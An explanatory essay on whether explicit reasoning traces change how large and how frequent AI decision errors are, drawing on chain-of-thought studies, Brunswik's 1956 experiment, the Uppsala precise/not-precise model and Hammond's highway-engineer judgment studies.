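# Do Explicit Reasoning Traces Change the Error Distribution of AI Decisions?

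## What an error distribution is, and what reasoning could change in it

An error distribution describes how often a judge (a person, formula or language model) makes errors of each size and kind. The error rate is only the share of answers that are wrong, so two judges can have the same error rate even if one makes small errors and the other makes large ones. Egon Brunswik argued in 1956 that intuitive judgments are often slightly wrong, while explicit analysis is usually exact but occasionally far wrong.

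Language models can now answer questions in two ways that resemble this pair, at least on the surface. A model can answer at once, or it can first write out its reasoning, sometimes at great length. Writing out the reasoning raises accuracy on many tasks, but its effect on the rest of the error distribution is less clear, including whether it makes decisions more consistent and whether it adds rare, large failures. A model could well become more consistent from one run to the next and still occasionally make larger errors than before.

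### Direct answers and reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. A direct answer has no such text before it. One way to get a trace is to show the model examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems with written-out steps before each new maths question, and compared this with a standard prompt whose examples had only questions and answers. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model's direct answer is 27, which is wrong. With steps, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. When the reasoning came after the answer, the model they tested did about as well as with no reasoning.

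The apple problem also shows how reasoning in steps might produce a large error. If the model had added the 20 in the first step instead of subtracting it, and made no other mistakes, it would have answered 49, which is further from the truth than the direct answer was. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that ended in a wrong answer and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a calculator error or one missing step, and the other 54% badly confused. We can infer little from these categories about how far each answer was from the right number, because a minor early mistake can change the final figure a lot.

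A reasoning model needs no solved examples because its developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained the first version of its model. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 attempts at each question and rewarded them for a correct final answer and the right format, without constraining the content of the reasoning. The traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On a maths problem, an answer off by one and an answer off by a million both receive no reward for accuracy. Training therefore lowers the error rate, but the reward does not act directly on the size of the remaining errors.

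A same-weights comparison, which runs one model with its reasoning mode on and then off, isolates the effect of the trace better than comparing a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning model, because two models usually differ in training data, size and much else. Alibaba's Qwen3 models made this easy because a training stage merges both modes into one model, and a short flag in the prompt switches between them (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used this switch at two model sizes, with prompt, sampling settings and grader fixed, to measure how often two wrong answers coincide (the collision index). Althoubi notes that an earlier researcher tried the same on a hosted model and found that the provider accepted the flag but ignored it. Even when the switch works, the test measures the effect of the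 trace, not of the training, because the model giving direct answers has also learned to reason at length.

Outsiders cannot run this test on the strongest models of late 2026. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets reasoning effort to "none", and the company does not show users the raw trace. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error if a developer tries to disable thinking, although Claude Haiku 5.5 still permits it at high effort or below. Same-weights evidence therefore has to come from other models, mostly open or older ones, and applying it to the strongest models requires an extra assumption.

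### Why one model gives several answers

This matters because a model often gives different answers to the same question. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable, but in practice answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. Occasionally the rounding changes which token is chosen, and the rest of the text can then differ too.

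In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs.

A direct answer may take a handful of tokens, while a reasoning trace may take thousands, and two runs can diverge at any token. Runs that diverge can still reach the same answer, just as two ways of working through a sum can give the same total. We can't tell from this alone whether reasoning makes final answers vary more or less between runs.

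### Bias, variance and repeatability

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a judge, asked three times, gives 104, 106 and 108. The average answer is 106, so the judge has a bias of 6, the part of the error that all three answers share. The variance is the average squared distance from 106, here 2.67. The average squared error, 38.67, equals the squared bias (36) plus the variance, as it does for any set of answers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of language models this way and define error-incoherence as the variance's share of the total. For the judge above, it is about 7%.

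Repeatability is how consistently a judge gives the same answer to the same question, whether or not the answer is right. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it from an agent's success rate *p* on a task, as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) scored correctness and consistency separately over five rounds of a graduate economics exam, with an irrelevant passage added to some versions of the questions. With that passage included, models without a reasoning mode gave the same wrong answer more consistently, while models that reason by default became slightly less consistent (their score fell by 0.015). Reasoning did not reduce the loss of accuracy, and measuring only consistency would have favored the models that kept repeating a wrong answer.

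Invariance, a separate property, is how far an answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options or the wording of a request. A model that always picks option A is perfectly repeatable while the options stay in the same order, but its answer changes when someone shuffles them. Rabanser and colleagues test invariance to wording by rephrasing each task five ways, because a customer may write either "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

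A trace could improve one of these properties while leaving another unchanged or making it worse, so a claim that reasoning makes models "more reliable" is hard to assess without knowing which property the experimenters measured. The evidence is best grouped first by that property, then by the baseline and by what the experimenters repeated.

### Two judges with the same average error

The size of the worst errors is the easiest property to miss in an average. Suppose two judges estimate a quantity. Judge A's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Judge B is exactly right 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, B's errors are also normal, but with a standard deviation of 44.7.

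The root-mean-square error, a common summary of accuracy, is the square root of the average squared error. It is 10 for A. For B it is the square root of 0.05 × 44.7², which is also 10, so the two are equally good by this measure.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly right | almost never | 95% |
| Median size of error | 6.7 | 0 |
| Off by more than 10 | 32% | 4.1% |
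| Off by more than 20 | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| Off by more than 30 | 0.27% | 2.5% |
| Off by more than 50 | under one in a million | 1.3% |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 60 |

Which judge is better depends on how large an error must be to do harm. If errors of 10 or more do harm, B is much safer. The two are equally safe if the threshold is about 21. Above that, B is worse, by a factor of nine at 30 and more than 20,000 at 50.

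B's distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors make up a higher share of it than of a normal distribution with the same spread. The usual measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the errors' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. NIST's *Kurtosis*, a reference page from the US standards agency, gives the normal distribution a kurtosis of 3 and classes anything higher as heavy-tailed. If a share *p* of B's answers is inexact, and the errors in those answers have standard deviation σ, the fourth powers average 3*p*σ⁴ over all answers and the variance is *p*σ². The kurtosis is then 3*p*σ⁴ / (*p*σ²)² = 3/*p*, which is 60 when *p* is 5%.

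The kurtosis of such a judge depends only on how rare the errors are, not on their standard deviation σ. If B's occasional errors shrink to a standard deviation of 10, the kurtosis is still 60, even though B now misses by more than 30 only one-twentieth as often as A does. A reasoning mode could therefore give a model a heavier tail by making most answers exact, without adding any large errors. Whether reasoning makes the tail heavier is a different question from whether it causes more large errors, and the second question is the one that matters for safety.

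Many AI benchmarks can't address either of them. Multiple-choice questions provide no size of error to measure unless someone rates how serious each wrong option is. Agents that take actions are more informative because their failures differ in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, describes heavy-tailed severity as common among them: most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. But severity is awkward to score. Rabanser and colleagues give a rule violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst possible act counts only four times as much as a mild one, and a scale of that kind can't register an extreme loss. They do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, arguing that an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

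### Three units of rarity

Judge B's 5% error rate could mean that errors are rare across questions, across repetitions, or across judges. In the first case, the judge always errs on the same 50 of 1,000 questions, by the same amount each time, and never on the other 950. In the second, the judge has a 5% chance of erring each time it answers any question. In the third, nineteen of twenty judges are always exact, and the other errs on every question with a standard deviation of 44.7. With enough answers pooled, the three cases produce the same histogram.

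These kinds of rare error call for different responses. When errors are rare across questions, asking again brings back the same wrong answer, and the error on those 50 questions is entirely bias. When errors are rare across repetitions, the error is entirely variance, and a second answer will usually contradict a wrong first one. The repeatability score of Rabanser and colleagues would be 1 for the judge that always gets the same 50 questions wrong and 0.81 for the judge with a 5% risk of error on every question. When errors are rare across judges, the group's pooled errors have a heavy tail, but no single judge's errors do. Even the one bad judge makes normally distributed errors, with a kurtosis of 3.

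Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard identity to split the total variance of a model's scores into the variance between questions, some of which are harder than others, and the average variance between repeated answers to one question. Experimenters can make this split for language models because the models can give truly independent repeats. They can rarely do so for people, who, as Wang points out, cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the variance between repeated answers was typically the larger part of the noise, which is a reason to distrust any comparison based on a single run.

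The word "variance" also doesn't always refer to the same unit. In machine learning textbooks, it usually means how much the results differ when a model is retrained many times, which is variation across judges. Hägele and colleagues hold one trained model fixed and vary the random draws, and on some tasks the examples in the prompt, so they measure variation across repetitions.

Failures that are rare across repetitions are also the hardest to catch. If a model has a 1% chance of going badly wrong each time it is asked a question, five runs, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, have about a 5% chance of showing the failure at least once. The eight samples per problem in Althoubi's experiment have about an 8% chance, and the minimum of 30 that Hägele and colleagues generally took has a 26% chance. Pooling many questions can reveal such failures, but one that appears only once in the pool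 could be rare on an ordinary question or common on an unusually hard one. Distinguishing the two requires more runs on that question.

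## How intuition and analysis err in people

The idea that intuition and analysis err in different ways comes from a small experiment on judging size. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, gave undergraduates the same problem in two versions. In the visual version, 28 students judged the size of an object in a laboratory scene by eye, with all the normal cues to distance. In the numerical version, 27 students, some of whom also did the visual version, read the problem as an exam question that gave the figures needed to calculate the answer. The correct answer was 8 cm in both versions. An answer of 16 cm would have been correct if the question had asked for the size that matches the object's image on the retina instead of the object itself.

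The visual judgments formed a compact, roughly normal distribution. Their geometric mean was 8.95 cm, about 12% too high, and exactly correct answers were not especially common. When the students calculated the answer, 13 of the 27 got exactly 8 cm, a smaller group got exactly 16 cm, and the worst answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The standard deviation of the calculated answers was more than ten times that of the visual judgments. Their geometric mean was 14.7 cm, close to the answer to the wrong question, even though nearly half the students were exactly right.

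Brunswik explained the difference by the cues that each process uses. Someone judging size by eye combines many signs of distance, none of them fully reliable. The estimate is seldom exact, but combining many signs protects against drastic mistakes. In a larger study of lifelike scenes, even the worst visual estimates were off by only a factor of three or four. A calculation uses a few exact inputs in a fixed sequence, so one wrong step, like the one made by the students who answered 16 cm, can produce a precise answer that is far from correct.

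Brunswik proposed distinguishing intuition from analysis by their distributions of error instead of by asking people to introspect. *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1984) later listed normally distributed errors as a mark of intuition and few but large errors as a mark of analysis.

The experiment supports less than that. Fourteen of the 27 calculated answers were wrong, so analysis was not usually exact. With so few answers, one student can also change the figures considerably. A single answer a thousand times too large raises the geometric mean of 27 answers by 29%. Each student answered the numerical problem only once, so the spread is across judges. We can't tell whether the 13 students who answered 8 cm would have made large errors on another problem, or on the same problem another day. Brunswik also questioned how typical the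 two tasks were, and thought one could list many conditions in which perception is bizarre and thinking is moderate.

### The precise/not precise model

To find out whether one person's errors follow the pattern, an experimenter needs many answers from that person and a way to separate the exact ones from the rest. In 2021, Joakim Sundh, August Collsiöö, Philip Millroth and Peter Juslin, psychologists at Uppsala University, built a statistical model for this, the precise/not precise (PNP) model. Sundh (2025), introducing a special section on noise in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, uses it as an example of how noise can be evidence about a mental process, whereas most statistical models in psychology treat noise as a nuisance to minimize.

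The model starts from a rule, g(x), that turns the facts of a problem, x, into an answer. For the area of a right-angled triangle, x is the base and the height, and the rule is half their product. On each problem there is a probability λ (lambda) that something disturbs the person's execution of the rule. If nothing does, the answer y is exactly what the rule gives. Otherwise the answer also contains a random error, which comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ:

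- with probability 1 − λ, y = g(x)
- with probability λ, y = g(x) + error, where the error has standard deviation σ

A person with a λ of .05 and a σ of 6 is asked to calculate the area of a triangle with a base of 5 cm and a height of 4 cm. In 95% of attempts, this person answers exactly 10 cm². In the other 5%, the answer could easily be as far off as 4 or 16 cm².

When λ is 1, every answer contains some error and the model reduces to ordinary regression with normal noise, which is intuition in the Uppsala group's sense. When λ is small, most answers are exact, which is analysis. Judge A, whose answers all contained normally distributed error, has a λ of 1, and judge B, who was exact 95% of the time, has a λ of .05.

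The two parameters describe the frequency and size of errors separately. The variance of a person's answers around the rule is λσ², so judges A and B could have the same root-mean-square error.

The researchers estimate λ, σ and any adjustable parts of the rule separately for each person, choosing the values that make that person's answers most probable. This calculation breaks down for exact answers, because a distribution with all its weight on one point has no finite density. The researchers therefore count an answer as exact if it falls within a very narrow normal distribution around the rule, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 in their triangle experiment. To check the method, they simulated people who each made 50 judgments with a preset λ. When they used the right rule, their estimates of λ had a mean squared error below .006, so a typical estimate was within about .08 of the true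 value.

### One person's lotteries

One participant's answers illustrate how much the assumed noise can matter. The participant had to name the highest price worth paying for a lottery. The Psychonomic Society's *Treating errors as the signal rather than noise* gives the example of a lottery that pays 20 Swedish kronor with a probability of .20 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value, the average return over many plays, is 4 kronor.

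Participant 24 named 32 prices. Twenty-five exactly equaled the expected value, and the other seven were mostly far from it. An ordinary regression on these prices suggests that participant 24 overvalued every lottery by about 61%, with noise of 39.3 kronor, although they had no such habit. The PNP model instead treats participant 24 as calculating the expected value exactly, apart from a share of inexact answers, λ, of .219 (7 out of 32). The noise in those answers, σ, is 92.6 kronor, which is large given that the most valuable lottery was worth only 64. Participant 84 offered about three-quarters of the expected value, with a σ of only 4.7 kronor. This participant never calculated exactly, so λ is 1 and the two methods agree.

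The 32 prices covered 16 lotteries, each shown twice. Since seven is odd, participant 24 must have priced at least one lottery exactly on one occasion and inexactly on the other. Nobody could have seen this inconsistency in an experiment where each person answers once.

### Triangles and irregular shapes

In their first experiment, the Uppsala group asked 46 people to estimate areas in square centimeters and randomly assigned each person to one of three tasks. One group read the base and height of a right-angled triangle as numbers, a second saw the triangle on a screen, and a third saw an irregular shape with the same area. Everyone judged 25 shapes twice, without feedback.

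| Task | People | Median λ | People whose errors were not normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle described in numbers | 14 | .05 | 13 |
| Triangle on a screen | 17 | .86 | 8 |
| Irregular shape on a screen | 15 | .92 | 3 |

The last column counts the people for whom a test rejected a normal distribution at the 5% level. In the numerical task, a median λ of .05 means two or three inexact answers out of 50. This is stronger evidence than Brunswik had, because the mixture of exact answers and errors appears within individual people, not just in pooled data.

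The results for the triangles on the screen were mixed, probably because every base and height was a whole number of centimeters. People who judged a side to be roughly 5 cm rounded it to 5, applied the formula, and sometimes got the exact area, even though they saw no more precisely than anyone else.

People with a lower λ also made larger errors when they erred. The rank correlation between λ and σ was −.34, and the data were about 26 times more probable if the two were related than if they were not. But this correlation pools all three tasks, so it largely compares people doing sums with people looking at shapes, and could reflect something about eyesight rather than analysis.

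### Errors without eyesight

The second experiment did not involve perception. Ninety people each solved numerical problems of one of six kinds. The researchers assumed that in every problem one quantity was the product of two others, and people had to find either the product or one of the factors. Four kinds had an obvious formula: plain arithmetic, the area of a plank, the distance covered at a given speed, and the expected value of a lottery. In the other two, people had to predict a student's grade from motivation and ability, or name a price for a lottery, which was the task given to participants 24 and 84.

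For the four kinds of task with a formula, the median λ was .25 or lower, and the typical answer was the exact result of a multiplication or division. For grades and prices, the median was about .75. The test rejected normally distributed errors for 87% to 100% of people in the formula tasks and for 13% to 60% in the grade and price tasks, depending on which number they had to find. So people can be intuitive about numbers, in the sense of always being slightly off, when they have no rule at hand.

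However, λ was no longer related to the size of the errors. The rank correlations were .13, −.07 and −.15 for the three numbers that people had to find, and none had statistical support. Analytic errors therefore kept their heavy-tailed distribution in purely numerical problems, but they were no longer larger. These findings are compatible, since a heavy tail does not require larger errors. The researchers suggest that evolution has tuned the perception of size unusually well. If so, the errors of analysis in the 1956 experiment look large partly because Brunswik compared analysis with an exceptionally accurate kind of perception.

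The third experiment concerned multiple-cue judgment, in which people estimate a quantity from several pieces of evidence. The Uppsala group reanalyzed data from 2007. Participants had learned from feedback over 300 trials to predict a number from four cues, and had then made 44 judgments without feedback, some of them outside the range they had trained on. In one version of the task the cues added up, and a rule that weights and sums the cues best fit the judgments of 56% of participants, though they applied it inexactly. Over the whole experiment, the median λ was .977 and the lowest was .854. The test rejected normally distributed errors for no one in the additive version and for 12.5% of participants in the other.

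These participants seem to have followed a rule and still erred the way judge A does. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who extended Brunswik's ideas, called such mixtures quasi-rational judgment. The evidence is weaker here than in the other experiments. The best-fitting rules explained about 72% of the variance in the additive task and 53% in the other task. Because the participants had not judged the same cases twice, the researchers could not tell how much of the remaining variance was random.

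### What λ depends on

Unexplained variance is a problem for the PNP model because λ measures departures from a rule that the researcher has chosen. In the triangle experiment, the researchers allowed a person's rule to be any fixed multiple of the true area plus a constant. Suppose someone forgets to halve the product of base and height. Every answer is twice what it should be, but a formula of this form still fits perfectly and λ is 0. Suppose someone else adds the base and the height instead. This person also calculates every answer exactly, but the best-fitting formula matches the answers on only 9 of the 25 triangles, so λ is .64 and the model would describe the person as mostly intuitive.

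A low λ therefore indicates consistent execution, not accuracy. Brunswik measured errors from the true size, so a student who answered 16 cm was wrong by a factor of two. The same answer contains no error when measured against the rule the student was probably using. The PNP model attributes much of the bias to the rule and uses λ and σ to describe the remaining error.

To check whether people use the assumed rule, the researchers ask them the same questions twice. A rule can explain only the part of a person's answers that repeats. If 90% of the variance repeats and the assumed rule explains only 50%, the rule accounts for about 56% of the repeatable variance, and the person was probably doing something else. This happened in one task, where people inferred a student's motivation from grade and ability, and neither multiplication nor addition described how they did it.

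Round numbers distort λ in the opposite direction. When only a few answers are plausible, a guess will sometimes match the rule's answer and count as exact. In the second experiment, each missing factor was one of four round values, a pattern people could have noticed from the other problems. The researchers think the median λ of about .75 for grades and prices is as likely to come from this design as from a real mixture of intuition and analysis.

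People can also give an exact answer from memory, without calculating it. Sundh describes a 2023 reanalysis of judgment experiments that repeated a small set of training cases. Psychologists had usually assumed that participants in such experiments judge a new case by its similarity to old ones, which should produce normally distributed errors. The PNP analysis indicated that many participants had instead memorized the cases and their values. Recall and calculation both produce a spike of exact answers, so the shape of the error distribution identifies a deterministic process but doesn't show whether it has steps.

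### The other meaning of intuition

Many people know the distinction between intuition and analysis from dual-process theory, the family of theories behind Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. These theories sort thinking mainly by speed, effort and control. Sorting it by the errors it produces can give a different result. The standard example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

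In dual-process theory, 10 cents is the quick, intuitive answer that the person failed to check. Sundh plots the answers from two published experiments and finds nothing resembling a normal distribution. In one of them, 62.6% of people answered exactly 10 cents and 33.6% exactly 5 cents. If people were estimating the price by feel, we would expect some to say 8 or 12 cents. The two spikes look more like the results of two calculations, an easy one that is wrong for this problem and a harder one that is right. Judged by its error distribution, the 10-cent answer is a mistake of analysis, like the 16 cm answers, although it is the most famous example of an intuitive mistake.

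A 2024 conference poster provides some direct evidence on which standard agrees better with people's own accounts of their thinking. *Do We Know What We Are Doing?*, by Collsiöö, Ericsson and Juslin, combined four experiments in which 284 people learned to predict the level of a fictitious hormone from two others. The researchers coded each participant's written description of how they had made their judgments as analytic or intuitive. People with analytic descriptions had lower values of λ, with a Bayes factor of more than 100,000 in favor of a difference. For speed, the evidence favored no difference between the groups by about 18 to 1.

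That result supports the error-based definition and counts against using speed to identify analysis, at least in this task. However, the response times come from the test phase, after training, when a practiced calculation may be as quick as a guess. The descriptions and the errors are also not fully independent signs of the same process, because a person who has worked out the formula can both describe it and apply it exactly. The poster, like the other tests of the model, comes from the group that built the model.

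A more basic objection is that intuition and analysis may not be separate processes. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to make 60 choices each between two stocks, using advice from four experts whose past accuracy was shown. They told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect. The second group took much longer and felt they had decided more consciously. Their choices were also closer to the best ones according to probability theory.

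For most people in both groups, however, the same model fitted best. It represents a decision as a network in which the evidence and the options strengthen or weaken each other, all at once, until one option wins. Forst and Glöckner found no sign that people who had time to deliberate turned to step-by-step rules. A choice between two stocks can only be right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the sizes of the two groups' errors would have differed in the way Brunswik described. But it does show that people can spend longer on a decision, and decide better, without changing to the kind of calculation that produced both exact answers and very large errors in Brunswik's work.

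## The cognitive continuum and the highway engineers

People who decide quickly and people who deliberate may be doing much the same thing to different degrees. Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, published a short note on intuitive and analytic thinking with Peters and Summers in 1974. Hammond (1980) then proposed cognitive continuum theory in *The Integration of Research in Judgment and Decision Theory*. The theory places intuition and analysis at the two ends of a line, with most thinking somewhere between them.

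This middle range is quasi-rational judgment, which Hammond thought most people would call common sense. A doctor who compares a blood test with a table of normal values, and then considers how ill the patient looks, is using both analysis and intuition. Hammond expected such mixtures to be the most common kind of thinking, because formulas seldom cover a whole practical problem. When several formulas are available, someone still has to choose between them without a formula. Hammond (1986), in *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research*, repeated that most judgments outside the laboratory are quasi-rational, but gave no count. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, point out that there is still very little research on how quasi-rational judgment works or how well it performs.

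Hammond also objected that psychologists usually defined intuition as whatever thinking is not analysis. He and his colleagues gave each end of the line its own properties:

| Property | Intuition | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency in applying one's own rule | low | high |
| Speed | fast | slow |
| Awareness of the process | low | high |
| Way of combining information | weighted average | rule specific to the task |
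| Errors | normally distributed | few, but large |
| Confidence | in the answer, not the method | in the method, not the answer |

The row on errors comes from Brunswik, who compared reasoning to a train at a junction with many well-built branches, only one of which leads to the right destination.

### What moves thought along the line

According to the theory, the task pulls a person's thinking toward one end of the continuum or the other. Suppose someone has to judge from more than five cues that are visible all at once, overlap in what they indicate, and have to be measured by eye. They will read each cue a little differently every time, so their judgments will be inconsistent. If they also know no formula for the problem, they will fall back on something like a weighted average. An average of many cues is usually roughly right even if the weights are wrong. A few separate cues with exact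 values, shown one after another, pull the person's thinking toward the other end, especially if the person knows a formula that uses them.

In 1976, Adelman, Deane and Hammond asked four expert highway engineers to judge the traffic capacity and safety of the same 50 highways. The engineers agreed closely with one another and with their own repeated judgments about capacity, but both kinds of agreement were markedly lower for safety. Hammond attributed the difference to the fact that all four engineers knew a formula for capacity but none for safety.

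The pull is only a tendency. People can analyze a problem that invites intuition if they have enough time, or guess at a sum if they are in a hurry. Hammond also expected people to move along the continuum as they work, changing their approach when it fails and keeping it when it succeeds.

### Twenty-one engineers in nine conditions

Most earlier research compared people's intuitive answers with the output of a formal model. Intuition could at best match the model, because the model defined the right answer and the researchers ran it with the correct inputs and no mistakes. Hammond and colleagues instead compared each person's intuition with that person's own analysis. They published their results as a report in 1984 and in a journal in 1987.

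Their participants were 21 expert highway engineers, each of whom volunteered about 20 hours. The engineers judged 40 stretches of two-lane rural highway in Colorado on three topics:

- Aesthetics, which the researchers scored against the opinions of 91 citizens who had seen film strips or photographs of the roads.
- Safety, which they scored against seven years of accidents per vehicle mile.
- Capacity, the number of vehicles a road can carry in an hour, which they scored against a standard procedure in the *Highway Capacity Manual*.

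For each topic, the engineers worked with three displays. The film strips showed one to three miles of road, and the engineers rated each road from 1 to 10. The bar graphs gave eight to ten measured features of the same road, such as lane width. For the third display, the engineers received only the names of these features, with paper, pencils and a calculator, and had to write a formula that would work for any two-lane rural highway. The theory predicts intuition for the film strips, quasi-rational judgment for the bar graphs and analysis for the formula. Among the topics, it predicts intuition for aesthetics, quasi-rational judgment for safety and analysis for capacity.

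All the engineers saw the displays in that order, at least a week apart, because earlier research suggested that analytic work influences later intuitive judgments but not the reverse. The drawback is that they had the most practice with the topics by the time they wrote their formulas.

The researchers placed the nine conditions on the line by adding up eight features of each, including the number of cues, how much the cues overlapped and whether the engineers had a rule for combining them. This task index ran from 1.8 for aesthetics on film to 9.1 for a capacity formula. A separate cognition index described how each engineer thought in each condition. It combined his consistency, how far his judgments departed from a simple weighted sum, the kurtosis of his errors over the 40 highways, and how much more he trusted his method than his answers.

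The two indices rose together for 19 of the 21 engineers, with an average correlation of .51. The tasks therefore shifted the engineers' thinking roughly as predicted, and the display shifted it more than the topic did for a given change in the task index.

The cognition index includes kurtosis, so an engineer whose errors have a heavy tail counts as more analytic for that reason alone, and we can't use the index to test independently whether analysis produces heavy tails. The researchers also rescaled each measure within each engineer, so the index can show that an engineer was more analytic with a formula than with a film strip, but not that he was quasi-rational in any absolute sense.

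### A decimal point and a minus sign

The largest errors came from slips in writing the formulas. Engineer 2 began his safety formula by giving each of ten features a weight of .10. He raised the weights of the important features to .12 and meant to lower those of the less important ones to .08, but wrote .8 instead, so the features he considered least important counted most. His answers had almost no relation to the real accident rates (a correlation of .071), and his average error was 44.2 on a scale he had intended to run from 0 to 32.

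An average error can exceed the whole scale because a formula of this kind doesn't limit its answers to a plausible range. If five of the ten features had the wrong weight, for example, the weights would add up to 4.6 instead of 1. An engineer rating a film strip from 1 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 9 points, so part of the difference in error size comes from the format of the answers.

Engineer 8 planned to start from a maximum capacity of 2,500 vehicles an hour and subtract an amount for each unfavorable feature of the road. An extra minus sign reversed this, and his answers correlated −.574 with the correct capacities. When the researchers removed the minus sign and corrected a second, minor error, the correlation rose to .879, and he went from the worst engineer on capacity to the best.

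Few engineers make a slip in a formula, but when one does, it spoils every judgment he makes with it. Engineer 8's repeatability would have been perfect, because running his formula again would have given the same wrong answers. In terms of the PNP model, he followed a faulty rule without any noise. His 40 answers would not have contained a single odd value that revealed the mistake. Someone could have found it by comparing his formula with a colleague's, or with his own judgments of the film strips. The researchers found it by checking the formula against what he had said he intended.

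Each engineer wrote only one formula per topic, so we can't tell how often the same engineer would slip if he wrote it again. A slip could come from a lasting misunderstanding or a moment of carelessness, and the two engineers' slips look like carelessness. If so, their errors were constant across highways but would probably have disappeared in a second attempt at the formula.

Twenty-four of the roughly 60 formulas contained at least one slip, though ruinous slips were unusual. To measure how much harm the slips did, the researchers correlated the answers from each faulty formula with the answers from a corrected version. A correlation of 1 would mean that its slips made no difference to the pattern of the answers.

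| Topic | Engineers with a slip | Median correlation between faulty and corrected formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 8 | .997 |
| Safety | 7 | .715 |
| Capacity | 9 | .668 |

The slips were about equally common on all three topics, but they were almost harmless on aesthetics. The cues for aesthetics had an average correlation of .56, and most engineers simply added them up. When a formula adds overlapping cues, even a large mistake in one weight may change the answers little. For example, if a formula adds eight equally important cues and a slip makes one weight ten times too large, the faulty answers have a correlation of .92 with the intended ones when every pair of cues has a correlation of .56, but only .58 when the cues are unrelated.

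Working in explicit steps was therefore not enough to produce large errors. The engineers wrote out their reasoning for all three topics, and how large an error a slip caused seems to have depended on whether the other terms in the formula could compensate. This fits Brunswik's explanation of why judging by eye is safe, but it suggests that the safety comes from overlapping evidence, which a written formula can also use.

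### How often engineers did better without a formula

Hammond and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between an engineer's 40 judgments and the correct values. By this measure, 11 of 20 engineers did better with the film strips or the bar graphs than with their own formula when judging capacity, as did 11 of 21 for safety and 3 of 21 for aesthetics. The researchers concluded that analysis, as people practice it, does not set an upper limit on accuracy.

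That conclusion is right, but the counts make analysis look worse than it was. Each engineer could beat his formula with either of the other two displays. If all three displays had been equally good, one of those two would have come first by chance for about 14 of the 21 engineers. The actual numbers are lower on every topic. The researchers also reported some evidence, strongest for aesthetics, that accuracy rose from film strips to bar graphs to formulas.

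A correlation is also unaffected by some of the errors that matter most in practice. If a formula made every road seem exactly three times as dangerous as it is, the correlation would still be perfect. The counts therefore compare how well the engineers distinguished better roads from worse ones, not how large their errors were.

The results for aesthetics and capacity are surprising given how the researchers chose the correct answers. For aesthetics, the answers came from people looking at pictures, which should have favored intuition, yet 18 of 21 engineers were most accurate with a formula. The researchers calculated the answers for capacity, which should have favored analysis, but about half the engineers did better without their formulas. Some of them could not fully remember the procedure. One said he knew the manual's method was a "legal way to go about it" but not the exact process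 or the numbers.

Hammond and colleagues attribute the success of the aesthetics formulas to how the citizens judged. A weighted sum of the cues predicted the citizens' opinions almost perfectly. The engineers had never tried to calculate beauty and could think of nothing better than adding up the factors, which 15 of them did. Those 15 had unknowingly written down the rule people seem to use when judging by eye, and their formulas applied it the same way to every road.

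To separate knowledge from consistency, the researchers used the lens model equation, a standard tool for analyzing judgments. In its simple form, when the cues matter only through weighted sums, it is

accuracy = knowledge × consistency × predictability

Knowledge is how closely the person's rule matches the best weighted sum of the cues. Consistency is how faithfully the person applies the rule, and predictability is how well the cues can predict the correct answer. For an engineer with knowledge of .95 and consistency of .90, on a topic with predictability of .97, accuracy is .83. A formula applied without slips has a consistency of 1, so the same knowledge would give an accuracy of .92.

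The researchers then compared the displays on knowledge alone, using the formula each engineer had intended instead of the one he wrote. The film strips or bar graphs now did better than the formula for 12 of 20 engineers on capacity, 12 of 21 on safety and 14 of 21 on aesthetics. The researchers took this to mean that large slips were not the only reason analysis often did worse.

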